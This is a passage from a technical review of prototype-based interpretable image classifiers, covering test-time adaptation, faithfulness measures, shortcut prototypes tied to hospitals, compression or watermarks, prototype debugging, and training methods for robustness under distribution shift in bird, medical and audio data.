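alignment = (sum of cₚ over top prototypes of the true class) / (sum of cₚ over all top prototypes)

The contribution cₚ is the prototype's activation multiplied by the size of its weight for the true class.

Activation consistency can stay high when matches go wrong. In the earlier fog example, species A's three activations fell from 2.40, 2.20 and 2.00 to 1.47, 1.90 and 1.70. If species B's three activations each rose from 0.8 to 1.0, activation consistency would be 97%, even though the head prototype now matches the foliage. If they each rose to 1.8 instead, the network would wrongly predict B, but activation consistency would still be 89%.

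The published results also separate the measure from accuracy:

| Network and method | Accuracy | Activation consistency | Weighted alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no adaptation | 51.9% | 88.2% | 70.8% |
| Birds, ProtoTTA | 60.1% | 91.9% | 82.6% |
| Prostate tissue, no adaptation | 31.6% | 88.8% | 51.3% |
| Prostate tissue, ProtoTTA | 55.2% | 87.7% | 60.4% |
| Dogs, no adaptation | 52.8% | 92.1% | 53.5% |
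| Dogs, SAR | 42.9% | 93.8% | 35.3% |
| Dogs, ProtoTTA+ | 57.7% | 91.2% | 64.4% |

All three columns rise together only on birds. On prostate tissue, the unadapted network has the highest activation consistency of any version and by far the lowest accuracy. On dogs, SAR has the highest activation consistency, but only about a third of the weighted evidence comes from the right breed.

Some of these figures may also be unreliable. Abootorabi and colleagues report how often the prediction for a corrupted input matches the prediction for its clean version. They include a prototype network for text, which correctly classified 92% of clean product reviews and 81% of corrupted ones after ProtoTTA. It must therefore have classified both versions correctly for at least 73% of the reviews, so the agreement must be at least 73%. The reported agreement is 51%, roughly what we would expect with two classes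 if the evaluation had mistakenly compared predictions for different reviews.

The 28% agreement on prostate tissue is possible but implausible. It would mean that the adapted network correctly classified the corrupted versions of about three quarters of the images it got wrong when they were clean, but fewer than half of those it got right. The 58% agreement for SAR on dogs is higher than the 52% maximum possible given the two accuracies. The evaluation may have paired the wrong inputs in some cases and combined different runs in others. Activation consistency depends on the same pairing, so the bird results, where agreement is consistent with the accuracies, deserve more weight than the rest.

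Weighted alignment tracks accuracy better, but partly by construction, because the network usually predicts the true class when that class's prototypes dominate the evidence. The weighting also tends to raise the alignment score, because prototypes of other classes tend to have small weights for the true class. Suppose one prototype of the right species has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, and four prototypes of other species each have an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.1. In absolute value, the right species contributes 2 and the others contribute 1.2 in total, so alignment is 62.5%, even though four of the five strongest matches are to the wrong species.

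Alignment also checks only a prototype's class, not where it matched. A prototype of a cowbird's eye that matches a branch still gets full credit if the bird is a cowbird. Unlike the stability score, which compares the annotated parts near a match before and after noise, neither of these measures uses location.

### Ratings by a vision-language model

To judge the matches themselves, Abootorabi and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a model that processes images and text. They drew 100 corrupted bird photographs across corruption types and severities. For each photograph and method, they gave the model the image and the strongest prototypes with their highlighted regions. The model then gave three scores from 1 to 5: whether the highlighted region covers a meaningful part of the bird (focus relevance), whether the region resembles the prototype (prototype match), and how convincing the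 explanation is for the predicted species (overall quality).

| Method | Focus relevance | Prototype match | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.14 | 3.66 | 3.53 |
| Tent | 4.03 | 3.64 | 3.59 |
| EATA | 4.18 | 3.79 | 3.75 |
| ProtoTTA | 4.30 | 3.86 | 3.78 |

ProtoTTA has the highest average ratings, but the standard deviations are between 0.8 and 1.0. Its improvement in focus relevance is 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.26 if the ratings for the different methods are treated as independent, so the improvement could easily be zero. Because the methods were rated on the same photographs, a paired comparison might be more precise, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

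The unadapted network's score of 4.14 for focus is surprisingly high if matches often drift to the background. Perhaps most highlighted regions stayed on the bird and the selected examples are unusual. The subset also includes mild corruptions, which may have raised the score, and the model that rated the explanations may have scored them too generously. Comparing the highlighted regions with the birds' part annotations could show how often matches drift.

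Weighted alignment correlates with overall quality at 0.53 across all methods and 0.68 for ProtoTTA alone. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to ProtoTTA suppressing strong matches to background noise. If so, the correlation with focus relevance should rise too, but it is 0.32 in both cases. Alignment therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in focus relevance, so it is a poor substitute for checking where the matches are.

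The experiment provides only weak evidence that correct answers had wrong explanations, because accuracy and explanation quality mostly fell together. When ProtoTTA predicted the right class, its explanations received an average rating of 4.62 for overall quality. Some of them could still have been bad. For example, if every good explanation scored 5 and every bad one scored 2, about one in eight would be bad. But the ratings don't suggest that misplaced matches were common among the correct classifications.

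### Sharpening a mistaken match

ProtoTTA assumes the predicted class is correct when it decides which prototypes to sharpen. The unadapted network misclassified nearly half of the corrupted birds, so some updates probably strengthen matches to the wrong species. The filter only partly prevents this, because it accepts an image that strongly matches any prototype, and Abootorabi and colleagues observed strong matches to the wrong species under noise.

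Experiments on other classifiers show that lowering entropy can make mistakes more confident. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) reports that entropy minimization reduced average entropy by 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for wrong ones. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Tent on small photographs with Gaussian noise and found that the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy tripled because of overconfidence.

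Low entropy also does not reliably show which solution is right. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an entropy-based method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. They adapted to one image at a time, which is less stable than using batches of 128. Still, the prototype loss doesn't use labels either, and different sets of matches could make it equally low.

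Nielen and colleagues explain how minimising entropy can compound a classifier's errors. A shift can move images of one class across the decision boundary, so that the classifier predicts another class too often. Minimising entropy then moves these images further into the wrong class, along with others near the boundary. The team trained a classifier to detect tumours in tissue from one hospital and adapted it to two others, where about half of the images contained tumours. Adaptation lowered the share of "normal" predictions from 62.8% to 52.4% at one hospital, close to the true share, but raised it from 85.0% to 100% at the other, so the classifier missed every tumour there.

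Their remedy divides each image's loss by the number of classes times the share of images that currently receive the same prediction. If 85% of predictions are "normal", an image predicted "normal" gets a weight of 0.59 and one predicted "tumour" gets 3.33, which reduces the dominant class's influence on the updates. ProtoTTA has no such correction, but its accuracy on prostate tissue rose under every corruption, so it evidently did not collapse there.

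For a prototype network, this kind of sharpening would show up in the explanation. Suppose a prototype of the wrong species matches foliage with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The rescaled value is 0.75, so the loss pushes the match upwards. If the image is still misclassified after the update, the user may see the same foliage with a higher score. The explanation could still be faithful, but it would be more persuasive. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) shows Tent's heatmaps concentrating on local regions as adaptation continues. This may have a similar effect, because a compact highlight can look more precise than a diffuse one even if it is in the wrong place.

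This doesn't have to happen, because all images share the updated parameters. If most predictions in a batch are right, learning from them can correct the others, as in the cowbird example, where adaptation moved the main evidence to the bird's distinctive red eye and replaced the auklet prototypes with cowbird ones. The ratings also suggest that ProtoTTA's remaining mistakes were not very convincing. If it classified 60 of the 100 photographs correctly, the average ratings of 4.62 for those and 3.78 overall imply an average of about 2.5 for the rest.

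But there is no matching calculation for the unadapted network, so we can't tell whether adaptation made the mistakes more convincing. The direct test would take images that the network misclassifies both before and after adaptation, and compare the wrong class's prototype activations and the ratings of the explanations at each stage. Abootorabi and colleagues' data should be enough for this comparison, but they don't report it.

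### What a prototype's picture means after an update

Adaptation also weakens the link that projection created between a prototype and its training patch. ProtoTTA changes the backbone but leaves the prototype where it was, so the same patch now produces a somewhat different vector. ProtoPNet's similarity score is steepest near a perfect match, so even a small difference can lower it sharply. Ma and colleagues' objection to designs without projection then applies here, because the patch may no longer be a close example of what the prototype responds to.

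Abootorabi and colleagues don't measure this drift. An operator could measure it by passing the prototypes' source images through the updated backbone and checking that each patch still closely matches its own prototype. That would require keeping the source images, which a network that displays training patches already keeps in part.

Bahumanya and colleagues measured how far adaptation moves explanations in ordinary classifiers. They applied 17 methods, counting no adaptation as one, to tissue images from new hospitals and patient groups, in 2,958 runs. A score of 1 means that the heatmap for an image stayed the same:

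| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | EfficientNet-B3 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing batch-normalisation averages | 0.63 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Tent | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| EATA | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The transformers changed little, at least partly because most of their parameters stayed frozen. If prototype networks behave the same way, adaptation would shift prototype matches more in a ProtoPNet with batch normalisation than in ProtoViT.

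Adaptation can improve a heatmap by moving it. If fog has shifted a head prototype to the foliage, adaptation should move it back. A stable heatmap doesn't mean that the adapted classifier is safe, since one method, T3A, left every heatmap unchanged but lowered a standard measure of how well the classifier separates the classes by 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bahumanya and colleagues recommend treating a changed explanation as a signal to review the system or return to the original model. In a prototype network, the operator could run the original and adapted versions side by side and flag images on which the strongest prototypes match different cells.

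Using a few correct labels avoids the risk of making the network more confident in a wrong class. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, studied networks that first score named concepts, such as cell colour, and then classify the image from those scores. On images from new sources, they found much the same failure as Abootorabi and colleagues did, with important concepts scoring too low and misleading ones too high, for example because a different stain made blue cells look pink.

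With four labelled images per class, they identified the affected concepts, set the misleading scores to zero and doubled the weak ones. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.3% on skin images and from 37.4% to 55.0% on one set of blood cells. Retraining on the same number of blood-cell images raised accuracy to 75.7%, but lowered accuracy on the original dataset from 99.8% to 63.0%. An equivalent for prototype networks would change how much each match counts and leave the backbone unchanged. The training patches would keep their meaning, but a head prototype that matched foliage would still do so.

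## Prototypes that depend on one hospital, scanner or file format

A prototype can match the right part of an image for the wrong reason. If the photographs of one species were all heavily compressed, or most X-rays of pneumonia patients come from one hospital, a network can learn to treat traces of the compression or the hospital as evidence for the class. It then works well on images from the same source and fails on images from another. Its prototypes may still look sensible, because a patch cut from an X-ray of a hip shows a hip whether the network responds to the bone or to the way the radiographer took the picture.

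Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that even a software update can cause a shift, so a hospital can be affected without buying a new scanner.

### Where a match is and which property counted

A similarity score is a single number calculated from two long lists of numbers. Some entries may reflect the shape of a head, and others the sharpness or contrast of the image. The squared distance adds up all the differences. In a simplified case where the two kinds of property occupy separate entries,

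d² = (difference in anatomy) + (difference in image quality)

Suppose that every training photograph of species A was compressed and no photograph of species B was. A's head prototype then contains traces of compression, and B's does not. In this invented example, the network sees two versions of the same photograph of species A:

| | Compressed version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| A's head prototype, difference in anatomy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
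| A's head prototype, difference in image quality | 0 | 1.0 |
| A's head prototype, similarity | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| B's head prototype, difference in anatomy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B's head prototype, difference in image quality | 1.0 | 0 |
| B's head prototype, similarity | 0.49 | 0.98 |

A's and B's head prototypes both match the head in both versions, but B's scores higher on the original. Checks of location would not catch this, because the box is on the head, the prototype's picture shows a head, and altering the pixels outside the box would change nothing. The explanation is still not fully faithful, because it leaves out the property that decided the comparison.

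*Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) makes the same criticism of part prototypes, that they show where a model focuses but not which characteristic the image and the prototype share. Its network first scores named attributes, such as how sharp the margin of a lung nodule is, and shows a separate prototype for each, so the user can see which property is supposed to count. But a deep backbone still produces the attribute scores, so a different scanner could change a "sharpness" score even if the nodule hasn't changed.

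A finer heatmap helps if the real feature and the artefact occupy different pixels. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) trained a ProtoPNet on photographs that included horses, and 15–20% of the horse photographs carried a photographer's watermark. One horse prototype highlighted the lower left corner of its training image, which contained both grass and the watermark, so the standard display could not show which of them mattered. The relevance propagation method introduced in the paper traced much of the score to the watermark.

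A heatmap cannot separate two properties of the same pixels, such as the shape of a head and the image compression in that area. To find out which one a prototype depends on, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

### The compression experiment

In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues studied how JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, affects prototype networks. They compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species, out of 200, to 20% quality. The same pattern could arise by accident in a dataset whose photographs came from several sources. They then tested the networks on two sets of photographs, one with the same 100 species compressed and one with no compression.

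As a remedy, they trained further networks in which every training image had a 50% chance of compression, regardless of species. The table also gives the accuracy of ordinary networks, which never saw compressed images:

| Backbone | Ordinary training, original test images | Compression tied to species, matching test images | Compression tied to species, original test images | Random compression, half the species compressed in testing | Random compression, original test images |
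|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Compression raised accuracy on matching test images by three to five points, even though it removed detail from half of the photographs. This was probably because the network could use compression to rule out half of the species. A developer who tested only on images from the same sources would have seen an improvement.

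With ResNet-18, the network's accuracy was 35 points lower on the original images, and the whole drop came from the 100 species whose photographs had been compressed. Photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so accuracy on them cannot change. If both halves contain about equally many test images, accuracy on the species with compressed photographs fell by about 71 points, which means the network recognised at most about 29% of their originals.

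Hoffmann and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly when compressed, noted the strongest prototype for each, and then gave the network the original. In their examples, that prototype's activation dropped sharply, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person. The strongest prototypes for one version were generally not the strongest for the other, so a user would have seen different evidence for the same bird. The accuracy figures cover the whole test set, but they show the change in ranking for only one photograph per backbone, so it's unclear how large the change typically is.

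Nothing in the displays pointed to compression. The user would have seen bird parts next to other bird parts, with scores that rose or fell for no visible reason.

Random compression reduced the gap between the two test sets from more than 30 points to less than two. Accuracy on original photographs fell by at most 1.9 points, and ResNet-18 did slightly better than with ordinary training. In the example photographs, the scores of the top prototypes became much less erratic but still changed somewhat.

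The remedy works because compression no longer predicts the species, but it requires a developer to know about the artefact and be able to reproduce it. Compressing an image takes one line of code, but imitating another manufacturer's scanner is much harder. If an archive already contains compressed images of only some classes, a developer can't restore the lost detail, but compressing the other images to match would remove the clue. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound has similar effects, but they did not test this.

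### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Two large public collections of chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, come from different American hospital systems. In *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) combined them to see when a ProtoPNet learns to recognise the hospital rather than pneumonia. They trained 11 networks, each on 1,099 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,099 without. From the first network to the last, the share of pneumonia images that came from ChestX-ray14 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, while the share of images without pneumonia that came from it fell from 100% to 0%.

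The results were clearest when all the pneumonia images came from one hospital system and all the others from the other:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same link between hospital and disease as in training | Almost 100% |
| Link reversed | Almost 0% |
| Half of each class from each hospital system | 50% |

A network that had learned nothing would score about 50% on all three tests. This network's score of almost zero on the second means that it identified the hospital nearly every time and predicted the wrong label from it.

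The network trained on a balanced mix was the most accurate of the 11 on the balanced test, but it reached only 63.9%, which helps explain why a small imbalance matters. If 70% of the pneumonia images come from one hospital system, a rule based only on the source is right for 70% of the training images, more than the network could get right from the signs of disease. At 60%, the rule is almost as accurate as using those signs. Gautam and colleagues found that prototypes began to pick up text annotations at a 60/40 mix. When they repeated the experiment with an easier task, telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, balanced accuracy was 73.0% and the effect was weaker, but it appeared at every unbalanced mix.

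The prototypes did reveal the problem. In the network with the 90 to 10 mix, one prototype for "no pneumonia" responded to several kinds of text printed on CheXpert images. But Gautam and colleagues saw this using relevance propagation. They describe ProtoPNet's own heatmaps as coarse and inconclusive, so a user who had only those heatmaps might have missed it.

Even after the hospitals were balanced, some prototypes still responded to shortcuts such as tubes, drips and other equipment. Chest tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung, whose X-rays were in the "no pneumonia" class, so the absence of a tube could count as a sign of pneumonia.

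Gautam and colleagues also tested how well the heatmaps identified the pixels that each match depended on. They replaced the half of the pixels that a heatmap ranked lowest with random values and measured how much the similarity fell. With the standard heatmaps, it fell by an average of 53% for the balanced network but only about 13% for the two networks that had learned to recognise the hospital. By this test, the hospital detectors' explanations were far more faithful, so a developer who chose between these networks by faithfulness alone would have picked one that could not detect pneumonia. The hospital detectors may have scored better because printed text is compact, so a heatmap can easily include all of it, whereas signs of pneumonia may be spread across the lungs.

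### Shortcut prototypes in skin and bone images

The best evidence that prototypes can help people find and correct such faults comes from Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. They trained PIP-Net on two public collections and on two sets of X-rays from a Dutch hospital group, then looked through the prototypes:

| Images | Task | Accuracy | Suspicious prototypes |
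|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Malignant or benign | 94.1% | Coloured patches next to the lesion |
| Bones and joints of the arm and hand | Abnormal or normal | 82.1% | Rotated text |
| Hips | Fracture or no fracture | 94.0% | A view used for patients who cannot move |
| Ankles | Fracture or no fracture | 77.3% | Casts and splints |

The coloured patches are calibration charts. They appear in half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones, so they are a perfect sign of a benign lesion within this collection. Nauta and colleagues found 43 prototypes that responded to them. To test whether the network relied on these prototypes, they used malignant images with coloured patches pasted in. They then switched the prototypes off by setting their weights in the final layer to zero, without any retraining:

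| Skin images | Correct before | Correct after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign with a patch | 100% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Before the correction, a pasted patch made the network miss nine out of ten malignant lesions, but afterwards the patch made little difference. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so it would not have revealed the fault or the repair. Accuracy was a poor measure anyway because 88% of the test images were benign, so calling every lesion benign would have been 88% accurate.

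PIP-Net has a short list of visual features that a doctor can look through and switch off, which an ordinary neural network lacks. The correction also shortened the explanations. For benign images with a patch, the average number of prototypes fell from 13.6 to 2.6, and these still provided enough evidence to classify nearly all of the images correctly.

The test was favourable, however, because researchers already knew about the patches, and Nauta and colleagues used existing outlines of them to identify the 43 prototypes. They argue that someone could have done this by eye, since only about 120 prototypes were in use. The patches are also brightly coloured and separate from the lesion. Compression isn't confined to one part of an image, so looking through the prototypes would probably not have revealed it.

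Some prototypes in two collections responded to text markers. One of the ten most important prototypes for normal bones responded to rotated text, but Nauta and colleagues did not test what happened without it, so its effect on predictions is unknown. Another responded to text in the upper right corner of some hip X-rays, but it had no weight in the final layer, so it did not affect the predictions. Both this prototype and one for casts and splints helped the researchers learn about their data. The casts and splints prototype revealed follow-up X-rays of ankles that should not have been in the dataset, and it counted as evidence of a fracture.

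The hip X-rays are a harder case because the suspicious prototypes looked like anatomy. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence of a fracture, 20 responded only to a view that the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Many immobile patients have a broken hip, so the view predicts a fracture. A user looking at the display would mostly see one hip matched with another, although some images also show the edge of the bed.

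When Nauta and colleagues switched these prototypes off, the network's scores fell to zero for about half of the images with that view. PIP-Net gives no answer in such cases, which is safer than guessing, but the zero scores show that the network had no other evidence of a fracture for those patients. The 94% accuracy therefore depended partly on how this hospital images its emergency patients. In a hospital that used the same view for everyone, the shortcut would produce false alarms.

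### When switching prototypes off fails

Switching a prototype off removes a shortcut only if the other prototypes do not also contain it. In their 2021 paper, Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on traffic signs after adding a small yellow square, like a sticky note, to every training image of a stop sign. Two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to show part of the square, so they removed those two and then retrained the final layer:

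| Stop signs in the test set | All prototypes | Two removed | Two removed, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the yellow square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Without the yellow square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

Removing the prototypes appeared to work, but retraining brought back most of the square's effect. The network again recognised most stop signs with a square, but still missed most of those without one. The other eight prototypes must have contained information about the square, and retraining gave them more weight. In a second network, trained with the square on only half of the stop signs, removing two suspicious prototypes had almost no effect. Relevance propagation showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree.

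PIP-Net may have been easier to correct because its training pushes each image patch towards a single prototype, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes often overlap. The artefacts were also in different positions, with the yellow square on the stop sign itself and the coloured patches beside the lesion.

This result is a reason for caution about methods that recalculate the weights after removing prototypes, because the new weights can restore a shortcut if the training data still contain it and the remaining prototypes still respond to it. One such method is that of Donnelly and colleagues, described earlier. They applied it to a skin-lesion classifier with 21 distinct prototypes, found ten that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and removed nine of them. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the final layer on a small set of images without the shortcut, so that the network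 isn't rewarded for using it. Checking either repair requires testing on images with and without the artefact, as in the experiments with patches and stop signs.

### Tests on images from other hospitals

Pasting a coloured patch into images tests one known artefact, while testing on images from a second hospital covers many differences at once, including some that nobody has thought of. The patients differ as well as the image quality, so this test also covers more than the artificial corruptions that lowered accuracy on prostate tissue.

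*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) includes a test of this kind. It introduces ProtoPDebug, a method in which a person looks at a ProtoPNet's prototypes and marks the patches it should not use. Training then continues with an added penalty:

forgetting loss = average over classes of [ highest activation of any of the class's prototypes on any forbidden patch ]

A second term rewards activation on patches that the person wants to keep. Unlike switching a prototype off, training with these terms changes the backbone, so the network can learn a replacement, which may be another shortcut. In a trial on bird images, the network stopped using tree branches as evidence for one species and began using a chain. All the prototypes were acceptable only after two rounds of corrections.

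The medical test used chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19. Earlier work had shown that a classifier trained on the same data relied heavily on annotations and on traces of how the images were taken. The training images came from two collections and the test images from two others:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | GitHub-COVID and ChestX-ray14 | PadChest and BIMCV-COVID19+ |
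| With COVID-19 | 250 | 597 |
| Without COVID-19 | 7,390 | 1,147 |

The standard ProtoPNet had an F1 score of 0.26 on the outside images, which rose to 0.54 after several rounds of feedback. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. Correcting the prototypes therefore helped on images from new sources, which is stronger evidence that the corrections worked than an improvement on the original images would be.

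But an F1 score of 0.54 is still low. If the score refers to the COVID-19 class, a classifier that labelled every test image as COVID-19 would reach 0.51. The comparison is also between two networks on the same outside images, so it doesn't show how much performance fell when the image source changed. The F1 score also doesn't show where the corrected prototypes matched in the new X-rays. They may still have matched the lungs, or some may have matched annotations that the training images did not contain.

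The training and test images came from different sources and also differed in how many showed COVID-19, about 3% of the training images and 34% of the test images. Butler and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how developers can mistake the cause of a failure. A model for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital, and its developers reweight the data to reflect the new patients. This barely helps, because the failure is caused by different monitoring equipment and has to be fixed by calibration.

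Prototypes could help tell such causes apart. The matches on any given X-ray stay the same if a disease only becomes more common, but a new machine that alters the images may lower activations or move the matches, even for the same kind of patient. A hospital could test for this by imaging a few volunteers or a test object on the old and new machines and comparing the similarity maps.

### How often researchers test the explanations

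*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys prototype methods in medical imaging up to 7 November 2026. It found 486 studies, over 80% of them from 2024 or later, and analysed 101 in detail. Only 26 of the 101 give explanations based on image parts or whole example cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

So at most four of these papers tested faithfulness at a second hospital, and possibly none did. The count does not cover the whole field, because for classification and segmentation Le and colleagues selected papers that introduced a new prototype mechanism and left out those that applied an existing design to a new organ or dataset. Some of the other 385 studies may have tested their explanations, including on outside images. The survey also excludes one-dimensional signals such as electrocardiograms.

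Researchers test prototype methods across hospitals for other purposes. Some methods in the survey outline organs in MRI scans from different institutions, or adapt to a new hospital by moving the new hospital's features towards those of the original one. But their prototypes are mostly averages in feature space that no user sees, and only nine of the 79 papers on tasks other than classification offer explanations based on parts or cases. The success of these cross-hospital methods at a second hospital is therefore little evidence about whether the pictures a ProtoPNet shows to a radiologist would still be right there.

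Le and colleagues regard shortcuts as a primary reason models transfer poorly between hospitals. Besides switching prototypes off, they recommend cropping images to the relevant region and training with masks that mark the lesion. These measures can prevent a prototype from responding to text and coloured patches, but not to the contrast or compression of the lesion itself, which remain after cropping.

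Some medical designs also do not base their predictions entirely on prototypes. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compares three designs for mammograms. One of them, BRAIxProtoPNet++, adds a second network that processes the whole image and, according to Le and colleagues, contributes to the final prediction. On images from a new scanner, this network could keep the diagnosis correct even if every prototype matched the wrong tissue. The displayed comparisons would then explain only part of the result.

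## Training prototypes to withstand a shift

A developer can switch off a shortcut prototype only after someone has noticed it. A developer who doesn't know what will change can instead train the network so that its prototypes depend less on how an image was made. Some training methods make the feature vectors less sensitive to changes in the image. Others tie prototypes to particular regions or concepts, or change only the prototypes and not the backbone. Researchers have tested these methods in very different ways. A method that keeps the predicted class correct may still leave a prototype that is meant to match a head matching foliage instead.

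### Adversarial training on bird sounds

Hoffmann and colleagues' adversarial training made matches harder to move but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* that such training can raise performance when the test data already differ from the training data. They used AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network that recognises birds by their calls. Its input is a spectrogram, which plots a sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. The training recordings typically capture one bird clearly, while the test recordings come from fixed microphones in the field that pick up background noise and several species at once.

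Training minimises

loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × L(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's output for recording x, y is the correct label, and δ is noise computed in a single optimisation step. The first term penalises wrong classifications, and the second penalises differences between the outputs for the clean and noisy recordings. The method also perturbs the network's weights slightly while it calculates the loss, which lengthens training.

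Heinrich and colleagues tried noise chosen to cause wrong classifications and noise chosen to move the feature vectors. They measured performance as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the recordings that contain a species get the highest scores for it. The table gives averages over seven sets of field recordings, and a separate stability score for the prototypes:

| Training | Precision, same backbone without prototypes | Precision, AudioProtoPNet | Prototype stability, AudioProtoPNet |
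|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Noise aimed at the feature vectors | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Noise aimed at the class | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The network without prototypes improved almost as much as AudioProtoPNet, so most of the improvement probably comes from a more robust backbone. AudioProtoPNet's largest improvement, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on recordings with heavy background noise and overlapping calls. Since all the test sets are field recordings, the results don't show whether the training hurts performance on clear recordings like those in the training set.

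To measure stability, the researchers picked a prototype at random and searched for noise that would make some part of the recording match it. Their score combines how much classification performance remains under this attack with how well the feature vectors resist matching the chosen prototype. When the training noise was aimed at the class, the first component rose from 0.18 to 0.52 and the second from 0.74 to 0.94, so much of the gain in "prototype stability" is a gain in classification. Neither component measures whether the original prototypes still match the same calls, and the attack was tested separately from the change in recording conditions. The experiment shows better classification under that natural shift and more stable prototypes under artificial noise. It doesn't show whether the prototypes are more stable under the natural shift.

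### A blank image as a stand-in for noise

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends training a network on the kinds of variation it will probably encounter in use, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with random compression. Shin, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PINet*, object that nobody can cover every variation this way, and their network learns from a blank image instead.

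The backbone first processes a real photograph, and the software records where its first layer responds positively. It then feeds in the blank image, keeps the first-layer values only at those positions, shifts them so that none are negative, and passes them through the remaining layers. The result is a rough feature grid that reflects the approximate layout of the photograph but little of its detail. Shin and colleagues found that it resembles the grid from a noisy photograph. A second set of prototypes learns to classify these rough grids, and three terms connect them to the ordinary network:

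loss = usual losses + 0.3 × (blank-image loss + feature loss + prototype loss)

feature loss = |G − Ĝ|

prototype loss = 1 − Σ cos(p, p̂)

The blank-image loss penalises the network for misclassifying the rough grid. G lists how similar the best-matching cell in the real photograph is to every other cell, and Ĝ is the same list for the rough grid. The prototype loss pulls each ordinary prototype p towards its counterpart p̂. None of this requires extra labels.

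Shin and colleagues tested the network on bird photographs with random Gaussian noise. Unlike most earlier studies, they calculated the consistency score, the share of prototypes that reliably land on the same body part, on the noisy images as well as the clean ones. These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Design | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Consistency, clean | Consistency, noisy |
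|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 69.4% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| TesNet | 82.8% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 84.0% | 74.9% | 70.6% | 36.2% |
| PINet | 85.1% | 80.4% | 70.9% | 52.1% |

Noise lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' network by 9 points and its consistency by 34. This is some of the clearest evidence that matches can deteriorate much more than accuracy suggests. A prototype stops counting as consistent when the share of images in which it matches the same part falls from just above 80% to just below, so the drop doesn't mean that half of the matches moved. The score also includes misclassified images, so it doesn't show how many correct classifications came with a misplaced match.

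PINet combines prototype scores in the same way as Huang and colleagues' network and is almost equally consistent on clean images, which makes its 16-point lead under noise more convincing. With a ResNet-152 backbone, PINet's consistency fell only from 62.3% on clean images to 57.4% on noisy ones. With a small vision transformer, it started lower, at 46.8%, and fell to 41.2%.

It is less certain that PINet's advantage comes from the blank image. When Shin and colleagues left out the step that restricts this image to the photograph's active positions, accuracy with ResNet-34 dropped to 53.6%, far below that of an ordinary prototype network. This shows that an unrestricted blank image lowers accuracy, but not how much a restricted one helps. The main comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative, a prototype network trained on noisy photographs. If that network did equally well, PINet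 would have an advantage only if it also helped with changes that a developer hadn't thought to include in training, such as fog or a new scanner.

### Restricting where a prototype can match

The alignment loss and masked training described earlier discourage a prototype from depending on distant pixels. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, make this impossible by cutting up the image before it reaches the backbone. A general-purpose segmentation model, SAM2, outlines objects and parts of objects. The software crops the photograph around each outline, enlarges the crops and processes each one separately. A bird photograph yields 11 crops, each with a single feature vector, and a prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any of them. Besides ProtoPNet's usual losses, training includes a term that pushes prototypes of the same class apart:

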